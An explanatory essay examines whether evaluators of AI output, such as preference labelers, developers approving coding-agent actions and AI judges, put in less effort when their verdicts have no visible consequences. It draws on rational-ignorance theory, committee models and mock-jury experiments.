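# Evaluator effort when oversight verdicts have no visible consequences

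## What evaluators of AI do, and how a verdict can lack visible consequences

Companies that build or use AI systems rely on evaluators, who are people or, increasingly, other AI models, to judge what a system has produced or is about to do. The evaluator's recorded judgment, or verdict, can be a label, a grade, an approval or a finding that someone broke a rule. Many evaluators give hundreds of verdicts and never learn what came of any of them. They may then look less closely, which would be hard to notice because a careless approval and a careful one leave the same record. Researchers have studied this problem in jurors, inspectors, crowdworkers and students who grade one another, as well as in people who check AI.

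A labeler reads a prompt and two candidate answers from a chatbot and marks the better one. Developers then use many such labels to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people prefer, and tune the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They can also train the chatbot directly on the labeled pairs. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes both of these standard methods. Much of this labeling is contract work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found that the workers earned a median wage of $15 an hour and were employed by 28 different vendors. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes collecting the labels from ordinary chatbot users instead.

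A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write code and run commands. A developer who works with one has to judge both its code and its requests for permission to act, such as by running a shell command or reading a file. These actions can do damage that never shows in the finished code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. So a developer's carefulness can vary with what they are reviewing, and their diligence with code is a poor guide to their diligence with the agent's actions.

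Other evaluators read conversations. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, human reviewers at the company assess ChatGPT conversations that its systems have flagged, and the company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

The evaluator can also be an AI judge, a language model that grades or classifies another model's output. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, used one for *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The judge re-graded work sessions that a safety pipeline had flagged, scoring each from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and again for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 in a more limited role, to pick out suspicious answers to their survey, and excluded nobody based on its judgment alone.

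### Four ways a verdict can lack visible consequences

A visible consequence is an effect of the verdict that the evaluator knows about when judging or learns of afterwards. Verdicts lack visible consequences for different reasons, and a remedy that addresses one reason may not address another.

Some verdicts change nothing. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers did not know about the swap, and their effort could depend on what they believed about the consequences, not on the actual consequences. But they knew they were in a test environment and not in their own codebases, so some of them may have guessed, correctly, that their answer mattered little.

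A preference label changes a model, but the labeler never sees the change, and even the company can hardly trace it. Liu and colleagues point out that training mixes the labels of many people and that developers then test the finished model on dozens of metrics, so its performance is a late and noisy sign of how hard any one labeler tried. Harm could also go unnoticed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a labeler's state during the work distort the labels, and that the distortion persists through the reward model into later training.

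Some verdicts count as one vote among many, or can be overruled by someone else, so the decisive probability, the chance that this one verdict settles the outcome, is small. In June 2025 about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed alerting Canadian police to a user who had described gun violence, and management decided against it, according to The Decoder. Months later the user became the prime suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Fortune (2026), citing the same Wall Street Journal reporting, says the employees themselves decided not to call. Whether management could overrule an employee who favored a report or colleagues could outvote them, no single person's reading of the conversations settled the matter.

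Preference labels work like votes too, and some companies have leaned on that. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts how Anthropic's researchers, in work from 2022, did not filter labelers by how well they agreed, and hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would pay off as well as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. A crowd does dilute one careless member. It does not dilute carelessness that many members share. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent labelers from their data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Each of those labelers had a small say, and together they had a large one. (Inconsistency need not come from low effort: some people have no settled opinion to report.)

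Finally, a verdict can matter to other people without affecting the evaluator's pay or standing. A rater at the vendor Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a video to be checked for rule violations might last three hours. The employer estimates five minutes for the task, and a rater who takes ten is paid for five. The public has an interest in the right answer, but the rater earns nothing for the extra time spent finding it. Quality does have some effect in these jobs, since another Telus worker described weekly quality-control tasks, and 31% of the workers surveyed had been suspended. But 86% called the standards for staying in good standing somewhat or very unclear. Workers who can't tell what their employer is measuring have little reason to expect a reward for extra care.

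These conditions can occur together. The same contract labeler may never see the resulting model, cast one vote among thousands, and earn as much for a quick label as for a careful one. If the labeler's effort lapses, we can't tell from observation alone which of the three conditions is responsible. Finding out requires varying one condition while holding the others constant.

### Effort, accuracy and decision threshold

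An evaluator may start to let more faults through without putting in less effort. Effort is the time, attention and evidence-gathering that go into a verdict, and accuracy is how often the verdict is right. The decision threshold is how much evidence the evaluator requires before giving an adverse verdict. It can rise, letting more faults through, while effort stays the same.

In this example, two evaluators review 100 cases, of which 10 are faulty. Both start with the same careful habits, shown in the top row. One then grows careless and approves every second case without reading it. The other still reads every case but starts rejecting them on weaker evidence than before.

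| Evaluator | Cases read | Faulty cases condemned (of 10) | Sound cases condemned (of 90) | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 100 | 8 | 8 | 90 |
| Careless | 50 | 4 | 4 | 90 |
| Stricter | 100 | 9 | 16 | 83 |

The careless evaluator does half the work and catches half the faults, but accuracy stays the same because missing four more faults is offset by wrongly condemning four fewer sound cases. (Approving all 100 cases unread would also give 90 correct verdicts.) The stricter evaluator works as hard as ever and catches one more fault, but accuracy falls by seven points. A manager who looked only at accuracy would reprimand the stricter evaluator instead of the careless one.

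Counting the faults caught is better, but it misleads in another way. An evaluator who read every case and marked one as faulty only when nearly certain might catch five faults and wrongly mark one sound case. By the catch rate alone, this evaluator looks almost as bad as the careless one. The number of sound cases wrongly marked as faulty and the number of cases read both help to tell the two apart.

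OpenAI has publicly changed a threshold of this kind. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, it wrote to the Canadian minister Evan Solomon that it had made its criteria for police referrals more flexible and would now report the account it had banned in June 2025. The conversations are the same, but a reviewer now has to find less in them to refer the account to police.

Thresholds also differ between people doing the same job. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked twelve people with grading experience to oversee an AI system that had marked student tests. Some looked for points the system had wrongly awarded. One disliked taking points away at all, reasoning that an extra mark does a student no harm, and looked for students the system might have failed by mistake. Two such overseers could work equally hard and make quite different corrections.

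### Measures of effort

Researchers can't observe attention directly, so they use proxies, of which time is the easiest to measure. Wu and colleagues found that completion times in one of their survey's recruitment channels fell into two clusters, and they dropped the 251 responses completed in under 13 minutes, though each had passed the survey's attention checks. For an AI judge, the closest equivalent to time is the amount of reasoning text the model generates before its grade.

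Time spent is an unreliable measure of an evaluator's effort. A slow evaluator may have left the desk. When pay depends on time, the time spent reflects the pay rule, so the Telus rater who stops after five minutes might well have wanted ten. A fast evaluator may also be right to be fast. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, but Anthropic thinks most of those prompts concern safe and routine commands. It is sensible to take two seconds over a request to list some files and two minutes over a request to delete them.

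Software practitioners say they check an AI agent's permission requests more carefully when the risk is higher. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of these, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Some of the 18 practitioners they interviewed said they pay less attention when the agent runs in a sandbox, a closed environment where a mistake can do little damage. These self-reports are probably flattering, but the policy they describe is a good one.

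The graders in the study by Faas and colleagues adopted a similar policy because they had only 20 minutes for 82 answers, or under 15 seconds each. Most began by re-marking everything, found this unworkable, and came to favor checking only some answers, either those with zero or full points, where they expected the AI to do worse, or borderline cases in which a student might fail. Some also suggested checking whatever was easiest or most fun. Timing the graders would not distinguish that strategy from the better ones. Whether an evaluator spends more time on riskier cases is more informative than the average time per case.

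A second measure of effort is which evidence an evaluator opens. Of the 115 practitioners in the full survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.9% said they manually review an agent's changes, 67.0% that they look at its logs or reasoning trace, and 31.8% that they check which file a permission request names. A software log of what people opened would be more reliable than these self-reports, but people may open evidence without reading it, and the evidence itself may be useless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a permission prompt for the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. A developer could study that prompt closely and learn almost nothing without opening the script.

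Researchers can also question evaluators afterwards about what was in the case. This exposes people who opened a document but did not take it in, and it helps check whether evaluators' confidence is justified. Of the practitioners surveyed, 73.0% believed they fully understood how their agents behave, while almost half of the interviewees admitted to partial understanding or none. But the questions partly test memory, and a good evaluator may weigh a detail correctly and forget it an hour later. An evaluator who expects questions may also read to answer them rather than to judge the case.

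The remaining measure is the share of known faults that an evaluator finds. The dangerous command in Anthropic's test was such a fault, and the testers refused it in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. This share comes closest to what an overseer wants to know, but it mixes effort with skill and the decision threshold. One tester never read the command, another read it and did not recognize the danger, and a third may have seen the danger and thought a test environment could withstand it, yet all three count as misses. The catch rate must also be paired with the rate at which the same people refuse harmless commands, since anyone can catch every fault by refusing everything.

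When evaluators label preferences, there may be no known faults for them to find, because people can legitimately prefer different answers. Liu and colleagues model the labeler as someone who either judges a pair carefully, so that the label follows the population's preferences, or flips a coin. Suppose a share *p* of people prefer answer A, and the labeler is careful on a share *q* of pairs. The labeler then picks A with probability *qp* + (1 − *q*)/2. If 90% of people prefer A, a labeler who is careful on only half the pairs picks A 70% of the time instead of 90%, and a company with enough labels can detect the drop. If people split evenly, the probability is 50% whatever *q* is, so a company that compares labels with popular opinion can detect carelessness only on pairs where most people agree.

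## When careful checking is worth the evaluator's trouble

An evaluator who has formed a first impression of a case can record it or look again. A second look costs time and makes the verdict somewhat more likely to be right. Evaluators who weighed only costs and benefits would take the extra care when

*g* × (*d* × *w* × *S* + *p* × *R*) + *m* ≥ *c*

where

- *g* is the gain in the chance of a correct verdict
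- *d* is the decisive probability, as the evaluator believes it to be
- *S* is the harm if the final outcome is wrong
- *w* is the weight the evaluator gives that harm (0 for someone indifferent to it)
- *p* is the chance that someone checks the verdict
- *R* is what the evaluator personally gains from being right when checked
- *m* is the satisfaction of careful work
- *c* is the cost of the extra care

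The inequality is an illustration, since hardly anyone calculates this before labeling a pair of answers, and several of the terms are hard to measure. But it shows which changes can offset others. Because *d* multiplies *S*, an evaluator may neglect even a serious error if this one verdict is very unlikely to cause it. The reward for passing a check doesn't depend on *d*, so it works no matter how many other people judge the same case.

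### Calculating the decisive probability

Suppose three labelers judge each case and the majority decides. One labeler's verdict matters only when the other two disagree. If those two are each right 80% of the time, independently of each other, then *d* = 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, because either of them can be the one who is wrong. With five labelers, the other four must split two against two. This can happen in six ways, each with probability 0.8² × 0.2², so *d* = 0.154.

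Suppose extra care raises a labeler's accuracy by 20 percentage points (*g* = 0.2) and costs £0.25. The labeler weighs a wrong outcome at £5 (*w* × *S*), takes no pleasure in the work and expects no checks. With three labelers, care is worth 0.2 × 0.32 × £5 = £0.32, which is more than it costs. With five, it is worth only £0.15. A 5% chance of a check, with £10 for being right, adds 0.2 × 0.05 × £10 = £0.10, just enough to make care worthwhile again. A company can solve the inequality for *p* to find the lowest rate of checking that would keep its labelers careful.

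The chance that one labeler's vote decides the outcome depends on how evenly a case divides people as well as on how many of them vote. Among 101 labelers, the chance that the other 100 split evenly is about 8% if each is 50% accurate, but less than one in ten billion if each is 80% accurate. A calculating labeler would therefore save careful checking for cases that others find hard.

### Rational ignorance

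Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, applied this reasoning to voters. His rule is that a person should acquire information as long as its marginal return exceeds its marginal cost. A citizen who works out which party is better gains nothing by voting for it unless that one vote decides the election. In a large electorate this is so unlikely that the return doesn't justify even a little effort, however much the citizen would lose under the wrong party. Economists call staying uninformed for this reason rational ignorance. All citizens might be better off in a well-informed electorate, but each gets that benefit whether or not they become informed themselves.

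Downs accepted that a rational person might still be well informed. Some people enjoy being informed for its own sake, which is the term *m*. Others expect a close election, want to influence other people's votes, or lobby the government. People also pick up some information without extra effort, for instance in conversation. Larcinese (2005), in *Electoral Competition and Redistribution with Rationally Informed Voters*, adds that political information is useful for private decisions. A well-informed voter therefore does not disprove the theory, and neither does a developer who reads an agent's code closely because they will have to maintain it.

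The conclusion depends on voters caring mainly about themselves. For someone who cares about everyone affected, the harm *S* grows with the population. In an evenly divided electorate, *d* falls only in proportion to the square root of the number of voters, so *d* × *S* rises as the electorate grows, and getting informed could be worth the trouble. In a lopsided electorate, *d* falls much faster, and even an altruist has little reason to study the parties. A labeler who thinks about the many people who will use the finished model is in a similar position to the altruistic voter.

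A group can decide well even if its members are poorly informed. *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (Martinelli, 2003) distinguishes two versions of Downs's hypothesis. The weak version is that individual voters invest almost nothing in information. The strong version is that the election is therefore no better than a coin toss. In the paper's model, each voter chooses how good a signal to buy. The signal is right with probability ½ + *x*, and its cost rises ever more steeply with *x*. As the electorate grows, *x* falls to zero, so the weak version holds.

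Whether the strong version also holds depends on how much effort the first bit of attention takes. If the marginal effort is appreciable even for slight attention, then beyond a certain electorate size nobody acquires any information and the result is a coin toss. If slight attention takes almost no effort, *x* can fall slowly enough for the large number of voters to make up for it. Suppose the effort equals *x* raised to some power. If the power is below 2, the chance of the right outcome falls to one half in very large electorates. If it is exactly 2, the chance settles between one half and certainty, at about 74% in one of Martinelli's cases. If it is higher than 2, the chance approaches certainty.

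For AI oversight, this suggests that many quick labels can produce a good verdict when a glance reveals something, as it may with two short chatbot answers. But a hundred people who glanced at the `python3 setup.py` prompt without opening the script would know little more than one person would.

### Committees that pay for their evidence

*Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (Persico, 2004) studies groups whose members gather information that takes effort or money to get, and then vote. Information is a public good in such a group, since everyone benefits from what one member learns, so members gather less of it than would be best for the group. A committee can therefore be too large.

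In the labeling example, hiring more labelers can make the verdicts worse. Suppose a careful labeler is right 80% of the time and a careless one 60%, and nobody checks them. Three careful labelers all have reason to stay careful, and their majority is right 89.6% of the time. The majority of five careful labelers would be right 94.2% of the time, but care is worth only £0.15 to each of them and costs £0.25. If one stops being careful, care is worth £0.21 to each of the other four, which is still less than it costs. If a second stops, care is worth £0.27 to each of the remaining three, so they stay careful. The majority of the five is then right 86.9% of the time, less often than the majority of three, although the company pays for two more labelers.

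Persico also found that requiring a large majority, or unanimity, to overturn the status quo can be optimal only if each committee member's information is accurate enough, whatever the members' preferences and however hard information is to get. Under unanimity, one member's vote for change matters only if all the others vote for it too. Members with noisy information seldom all agree, so they would have little reason to study the case.

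A group can also strengthen the incentive by changing how much evidence it demands. If all its members are inclined to approve a proposal and would do so on slight evidence, none of them has much reason to look for more. Li and Suen (2009), in *Decision-making in Committees*, show that such a group can do better by committing to reject the proposal unless the evidence is strong, because members who want approval must then find that evidence. However, the group will sometimes reject a proposal that the evidence, on balance, supports. Gerardi and Yariv (2007), in *Information Acquisition in Committees*, reach a related result for a designer who collects members' reports. Deliberately making imperfect use of the reports can lead more members to gather information and improve decisions overall. Both schemes require a commitment that is hard to keep, since everyone will be tempted to follow the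 evidence once it is in.

Outside help can also reduce effort. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025) models a committee that gets information from its members and a lobbyist, and finds that members gather none themselves when the lobbyist provides enough. In the inequality, a briefing lowers *g* because a second look adds less to what the evaluator already knows. For the same reason, a reviewer who gets an AI-written summary of each case might stop reading the cases.

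### Rational inattention

Attention comes in degrees, but in the inequality an evaluator is either careful or not. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) reviews a theory that the economist Christopher Sims set out in 2003. The theory assumes that all the information is available but costly to process, and that people choose what to attend to and how closely. In the standard version, the cost is the expected reduction in uncertainty multiplied by a constant cost per unit, λ.

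If an evaluator thinks two answers are equally likely to be better and values a correct verdict at *U*, the best policy is to check just carefully enough to be right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/λ)). In the labeling example, *U* is *d* × *w* × *S* + *p* × *R*, which comes to £1.60 with three labelers and £0.77 with five. If λ is such that the evaluator is right 80% of the time with three labelers, accuracy falls to 66% with five, provided the others stay at 80%. The 5% chance of a check raises it to 75%. Effort therefore declines gradually and only partly recovers, rather than switching off and on again as it does under the inequality.

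The theory also implies that an evaluator might stop looking altogether when faults are rare enough. If λ and the £1.60 stay the same, and missing a fault is as bad for the evaluator as condemning a sound case, the best policy is to approve everything unread once fewer than 20% of cases are faulty. Approval is then already right more than 80% of the time, and looking adds too little to be worthwhile. If missing a fault is worse than a false alarm, faults must be even rarer before approving everything unread is the best policy.

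In their review, Maćkowiak and colleagues derive the general result that people's choices follow the facts more closely when the stakes are higher or information is easier to acquire. They acknowledge that most models of costly information predict the same. An experiment in which evaluators try harder when more is at stake would therefore support these models in general, not rational inattention in particular.

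### How well people fit the model

Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2016), in *Voting with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, tested this family of models with 368 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Each group had to guess by majority vote whether its jar was red or blue. Before voting, each member could pay to draw a ball whose color matched the jar 70% of the time. In the main comparison, a ball cost 8 cents, and every member earned a dollar if the group guessed right.

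A ball raises a member's accuracy from 50% to 70%, so buying one pays if 0.2 × *d* × 100 cents is at least 8 cents, which requires *d* to be at least 0.4. In a group of three whose other members both buy, *d* is 0.42, so everyone should buy. It can't exceed 0.31 in a group of seven and is lower still in a group of 13, so nobody should buy in either. The students bought a ball 58% of the time in groups of three, 51% in groups of seven and 46% in groups of 13. This decline was in the predicted direction, but it was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the predicted fall from 100% to zero. The groups' accuracy rose with size, from 64.5% to 76%.

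The theory's predictions were much more accurate when the ball always matched the jar. In that case, purchases fell from 82% in groups of three to 56% in groups of seven, compared with predictions of 83% and 45%, and the groups' accuracy fell from 99% to 95%. People seem to leave the work to others, at least when one informed member can clearly help the group a lot.

Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues (2017), in *Ignorance and bias in collective decisions*, ran a similar experiment in Mexico City and found no effect of group size. Under majority rule, members bought information 33% of the time whether the group had three members or seven. Under unanimity, they bought it 27% of the time at both sizes. In groups of three, this was about half of what the theory predicted. Most members who had bought nothing under majority rule voted anyway, although they were free to abstain. The researchers explain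 the results by suggesting that about 40% of the participants trusted their hunches. People who do this see little to gain from looking (a low *g*) even when their vote is likely to be decisive, so telling them how much it matters may not make them look.

People can also misjudge *d*. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Duffy and Tavits in which many voters greatly overestimated the chance that their vote would be decisive, though the error shrank with experience. Someone who acted as if they were deciding alone would buy the 8-cent ball in a group of any size. Overestimating *d* could therefore explain the excess buying in large groups, but not why so many members of small groups bought nothing. It also doesn't explain why members of groups of three bought the ball 27% of the time when it cost 25 cents, since even a sole decision-maker would gain only 20 cents from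 it on average. Bhattacharya and colleagues favor a mixture of random error and dislike of risk as the explanation.

The stakes in Pittsburgh were also tiny. Given how often the others bought, a ball in a group of seven cost 8 cents and returned about 5.5, so the mistake of buying one lost less than 3 cents. Evaluators who lose unpaid minutes on every case have a stronger reason to judge correctly whether the effort is worthwhile. The students' habits also differed. In the groups of seven, 39% bought a ball in every round and 29% never did. An average level of effort can therefore hide one group of evaluators who are consistently careful and another who barely check.

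Outside the laboratory, millions of people vote in elections that they have almost no chance of deciding, and some study the candidates first. Many people also do careful work that nobody will check. For the inequality to hold in such cases, *m* must be large, meaning that duty, habit and a sense that the work is meaningful matter a lot to these people. But a term that can be made as large as necessary can explain any behavior after the fact. It becomes useful only when an experimenter changes it, or holds it steady while changing something else. The Pittsburgh experimenters tried to hold it steady by describing the task without mentioning votes or juries, to avoid arousing a sense of civic duty.

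### Telling calculation from other causes

Evaluators may make little effort because they have weighed the consequences, the work has lost its meaning for them, they are tired, or they are relying on other people. Each cause predicts a different pattern of effort.

| Possible cause | What would support it | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calculation of consequences | Doubling the stakes makes up for halving the decisive probability | Evaluators who know the odds work equally hard at *d* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.03 |
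| Loss of meaning | Effort falls when the work goes to waste, though accuracy still earns the same pay | News of what past verdicts led to makes no difference |
| Tiredness | Effort falls over a session with cases in random order, and recovers after a break | Effort is low from the first case |
| Reliance on others | Effort falls when a colleague is known to be careful, even if the evaluator's own verdict is final | Effort depends on *d* and not on who else is working |

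Some of these causes overlap. Telling labelers that nobody will use their labels sets *d* to zero, but it may also make the work less satisfying, so a drop in effort would fit either explanation. Paying for accuracy on every label helps to separate the two, because a calculating labeler then still has a reason to be careful. Tiredness makes careful checking harder, so a calculating evaluator will also put in less effort as a session goes on. If a late case with very high stakes gets full attention, the evaluator was saving effort and had not run out of it.

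Relying on others is also partly a calculation, since careful colleagues lower *d*. In the example with five labelers, *d* is 0.35 if the other four are careless and 0.15 if they are careful, so a calculating labeler should put in less effort after learning that colleagues are careful. *Voter motivation and the quality of democratic choice* reports the opposite. In that experiment, players could sign a petition to have a decision made by vote. A successful petition made them optimistic that others would get informed, and this optimism led them to get informed themselves. The effect was stronger than that of cutting the cost of information from high to intermediate. People who expect effort from others may want to match it, which is a reason to let evaluators see that their colleagues are careful.

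The calculation also predicts that the decision threshold stays the same when a verdict is less likely to be decisive. In the model that Li and Suen use, a member compares the two possible errors, each weighted by its severity and its probability. If missing a fault is four times as bad as condemning a sound case, the evaluator should condemn whenever the chance of a fault is above 20%. A lower decisive probability reduces the expected harm from both errors in the same proportion, so the threshold stays at 20%, even though the evaluator would gather less evidence and more verdicts would follow first impressions. If evaluators start to condemn on weaker evidence after learning that their verdict is only advisory, something else has changed. For example, they may feel less troubled than before about condemning an innocent person, but no less troubled about letting a guilty one go.

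## Jurors whose verdict does not bind

Researchers can test that prediction with juries by giving the same case to people whose verdict will count and to people whose verdict won't. Most experiments on juries use mock jurors, often students, who read or watch an invented case and know that their verdict will punish nobody. In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), the US Supreme Court discounted several studies of mock jurors partly because the participants were not deciding an actual defendant's fate. This objection matters only if mock jurors take less care than real ones or convict on different evidence. Bornstein and McCabe (2005), in *Jurors of the Absurd?*, found only five studies that had tested this directly, all published between 1974 and 1986.

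### Five direct tests

In Diamond and Zeisel (1974), three juries sat through each of ten criminal trials in a federal court in Illinois. One was the real jury. The researchers drew the second at random from the jury pool and formed the third from people whom the lawyers had rejected. All three heard the whole trial in the courtroom, received the standard fee and deliberated in separate rooms, but the two extra juries knew that their verdict would not affect the defendant.

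The other four studies took place in universities and used cases of student misconduct. In each, some students were led to believe that the case was real, and others knew it was an exercise. In the experiments in *Guilty or Not Guilty?* (Wilson and Donnerstein, 1977), the charge was stealing an exam and distributing the questions.

Kerr and colleagues (1979) worked harder to make their story believable. The story was that a student at a nearby campus had destroyed university property and that the case had been moved because of publicity. A man in a coat and tie posed as the cochairman of the university's discipline committee and reminded the jurors how important their task was. An accomplice posing as a juror said she had read about the case in the student newspaper, and the experimenters excused her.

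Suggs and Berman (1979) asked students about the penalty for plagiarism. Some served in effect as an advisory jury: they heard that a department chair had a real case and wanted students' opinions, which would be considered carefully but might not decide the outcome. Kaplan and Krupa (1986) had students judge a classmate accused of cheating on an exam they had all taken. They varied the strength of the evidence, the severity of the penalty, who chose the punishment, and whether the verdict seemed binding.

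| Study | Group deliberation | Did jurors believe the verdict counted? | Result when it seemed to count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond and Zeisel | Yes | Real juries knew it did | Fewer convictions |
| Wilson and Donnerstein | No | Not reported | More convictions |
| Kerr and colleagues | Yes, up to 45 minutes | 7 of 108 were suspicious or confused | No difference |
| Suggs and Berman | No | 30% had no doubt that the case was real | No overall difference in penalties |
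| Kaplan and Krupa | No | Three saw through the story and were excluded | More convictions if the evidence was weak and jurors chose the punishment |

### Signs of effort

Only one of the five studies, by Wilson and Donnerstein, found a difference in something close to effort. In their third experiment, students who thought the case was real recalled more of the evidence about what had happened. Their first experiment also suggests that students made more effort when they thought the case was real. Whether the defendant had an attractive character swayed verdicts of guilt only among students who knew the case was hypothetical.

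A theory that MacCoun (2005) describes in *Comparing Legal Factfinders* would explain both results. Under this theory, people with little motivation to examine an argument rely on superficial cues, such as whether someone is attractive, while motivated people respond more to the quality of the argument. But the pattern was inconsistent, because the defendant's character affected the recommended punishment in both groups, and in the second experiment the defendant's looks affected neither group.

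Suggs and Berman's students gave milder penalties after mitigating testimony, but only if they thought their opinion might have some effect. Students given a hypothetical case chose much the same penalty with or without the testimony. They may have read it carelessly, or they may have read it carefully but seen no point in showing mercy to a defendant who didn't exist. Testing what they remembered would help distinguish these explanations.

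Kerr and colleagues found no difference in how long the two kinds of jury deliberated. Their 45-minute limit could have hidden a difference if many juries in both groups ran out of time. Deliberation time is also a poor measure of care, because a jury that argues for longer may simply disagree more. The field study in Illinois provides no evidence on this question, since the researchers could not observe the real juries' deliberations.

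So the only direct evidence that jurors try harder when their verdict counts is better recall in one experiment. The effect could be larger in other kinds of work, because judging a case is unusually interesting. Bornstein and McCabe have seen deliberations about hypothetical people become heated, and MacCoun cites an experiment in which even mock jurors with little motivation to scrutinize evidence were sensitive to the quality of the arguments. In the inequality from the previous section, *m*, the satisfaction of careful work, may be high enough to keep mock jurors careful when their verdict decides nothing. A labeler comparing the three-hundredth pair of chatbot answers can't count on the same satisfaction. Even a firm finding that mock jurors work as hard as real ones would therefore be weak evidence that labelers don't need to see consequences.

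### Conviction rates and thresholds

The studies found opposite effects on conviction rates. The real juries in Illinois convicted less often than the extra juries, which would be consistent with demanding more evidence before sending someone to prison. But in all three of Wilson and Donnerstein's experiments, the students who thought the case was real convicted more often.

Kaplan and Krupa suspected the difference lay in the penalty, since a criminal sentence is much harsher than anything a university can impose. But in their experiment, students who believed the case was real convicted more often on weak evidence whether the punishment was mild or severe, as long as the students controlled the punishment. Kaplan and Krupa suggested that personal involvement mattered instead. The students had all sat the exam and may have resented the idea that someone had cheated on it.

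This explanation fits the theory of thresholds fairly well. A juror who thinks that convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one should convict only when at least 90% sure of guilt. Both errors do more harm in a real case, as MacCoun points out, so real jurors won't necessarily be more cautious than mock jurors. If both errors become worse in the same proportion, the threshold stays at 90%. If students who sat the exam mind a cheat going unpunished three times as much as before, and their concern for the innocent doesn't change, the ratio falls to three to one and the threshold to 75%. Jurors who can see the person they might send to prison could shift the other way, towards a higher threshold.

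The theory fits opposite results in different cases, but it can predict the direction of a shift only if we know whom each error would hurt and how much the evaluators care about those people. An AI company that tells its reviewers that their verdicts have real consequences should expect the same uncertainty. Reviewers who think mainly about the user whose account they might close could become more lenient, while those who think mainly about possible victims could become stricter.

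Conviction rates are also a poor measure of the threshold, because a change in effort can change them too. If the prosecution's case sounds convincing but rests on a witness who could not have seen the defendant's face, careful jurors will notice and acquit more often than careless ones. If guilt can be proved only by comparing several documents, careful jurors will convict more often. Wilson and Donnerstein's students remembered more evidence and also convicted more often when they thought the case was real. They may have lowered their threshold or better understood the case against the defendant.

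Kerr and colleagues addressed the threshold more directly by comparing jurors' criterion for reasonable doubt, and found no difference when the case seemed real. Those jurors did think the verdict mattered more to the defendant, so believing that a verdict has serious consequences does not always change how much evidence people demand.

### Weaknesses of the tests

Disbelief could have hidden an effect of consequences in the university studies. In Suggs and Berman's advisory group, 53% had some doubt that the case was real, 15% had strong doubts and 1% were sure it was fake. Of the same group, 64% doubted that their opinion would affect the decision. If only the 30% with no doubts about the case changed their behavior, the average difference between the groups would be less than a third of the effect on those students. Wilson and Donnerstein drew their jurors from a psychology course, where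 students might expect to be deceived. According to Bornstein and McCabe, Kaplan and Krupa asked only for general comments on the procedure, and may have missed some students who saw through it.

Kerr and colleagues had the best evidence that their university jurors believed the story. Even the seven who were suspicious or confused wrote that they had treated the case as genuine to be safe. The study found no difference in verdicts, sentences, deliberation time or criterion for reasonable doubt, so it is the best evidence against a large effect on jurors. However, it is one study of one case, which the jurors read in a transcript.

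The Illinois study did not have to deceive the real juries, but it covered only ten trials. Over ten trials, a real jury and one extra jury would have to disagree at least six times, always in the same direction, before a standard statistical test ruled out chance at the 5% level. The lawyers had also removed people they didn't want from the real juries, while the extra juries consisted of those removed people or of people the lawyers had never questioned. Either this selection or the lack of consequences could have produced the extra convictions.

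Three of the five studies recorded only what individuals decided on their own. According to a review of research from 1955 to 1999, cited by Bornstein and McCabe, deliberation reverses the majority's initial preference in about one trial in ten. Discussion could make up for some members' inattention, since one careful juror can tell the rest what they missed. It could also encourage members to leave the work to others. There are too few comparisons to show whether either effect depends on the verdict having consequences.

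### Shadow juries and placebo trials

Shadow juries, which watch a real trial alongside the real jury and then deliberate, offer a better test. Researchers need no actors or invented evidence, and they can record everything the shadow jury says. Researchers in Oxford used this method at thirty trials in the 1970s, Zeisel and Diamond published a report on twelve Illinois cases in 1978, and a more recent Korean study also used it. Ross (2024), in *Mock Juries, Real Trials*, argues for more of this research.

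Shadow jurors know that their verdict has no effect, so comparing them with the real jury comes close to isolating the effect of consequences. If the court chose both juries at random from the people the lawyers had accepted, the lawyers' selection would no longer distort the comparison. But in most places secrecy rules keep researchers out of the real jury's deliberations, so researchers could compare verdicts and deliberation times but not how thoroughly each jury discussed the evidence.

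In *Placebo Trials*, Stillwell proposes staged trials that look real to the jurors, though the judge, lawyers and defendant all know that no crime took place. The prosecution would always fail to prove some element of the charge, so acquittal would always be the right verdict. Two sets of juries would see largely the same trial, with one feature changed, and researchers would compare their acquittal rates. The researchers could also watch the deliberations, because Stillwell believes jury secrecy laws would not apply. The idea remains a proposal.

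Among other features, Stillwell wants to vary whether jurors know that placebo trials exist. Stillwell expects jurors who know to be more careful in every case, because they could later learn that they had served on a placebo trial and got it wrong. In the inequality, that possibility raises *p*, the chance that someone checks the verdict, without changing the decisive probability in real cases. The jurors would hear that the right verdict in a placebo trial could be guilty or not guilty, to stop them from acquitting whenever they suspected a test.

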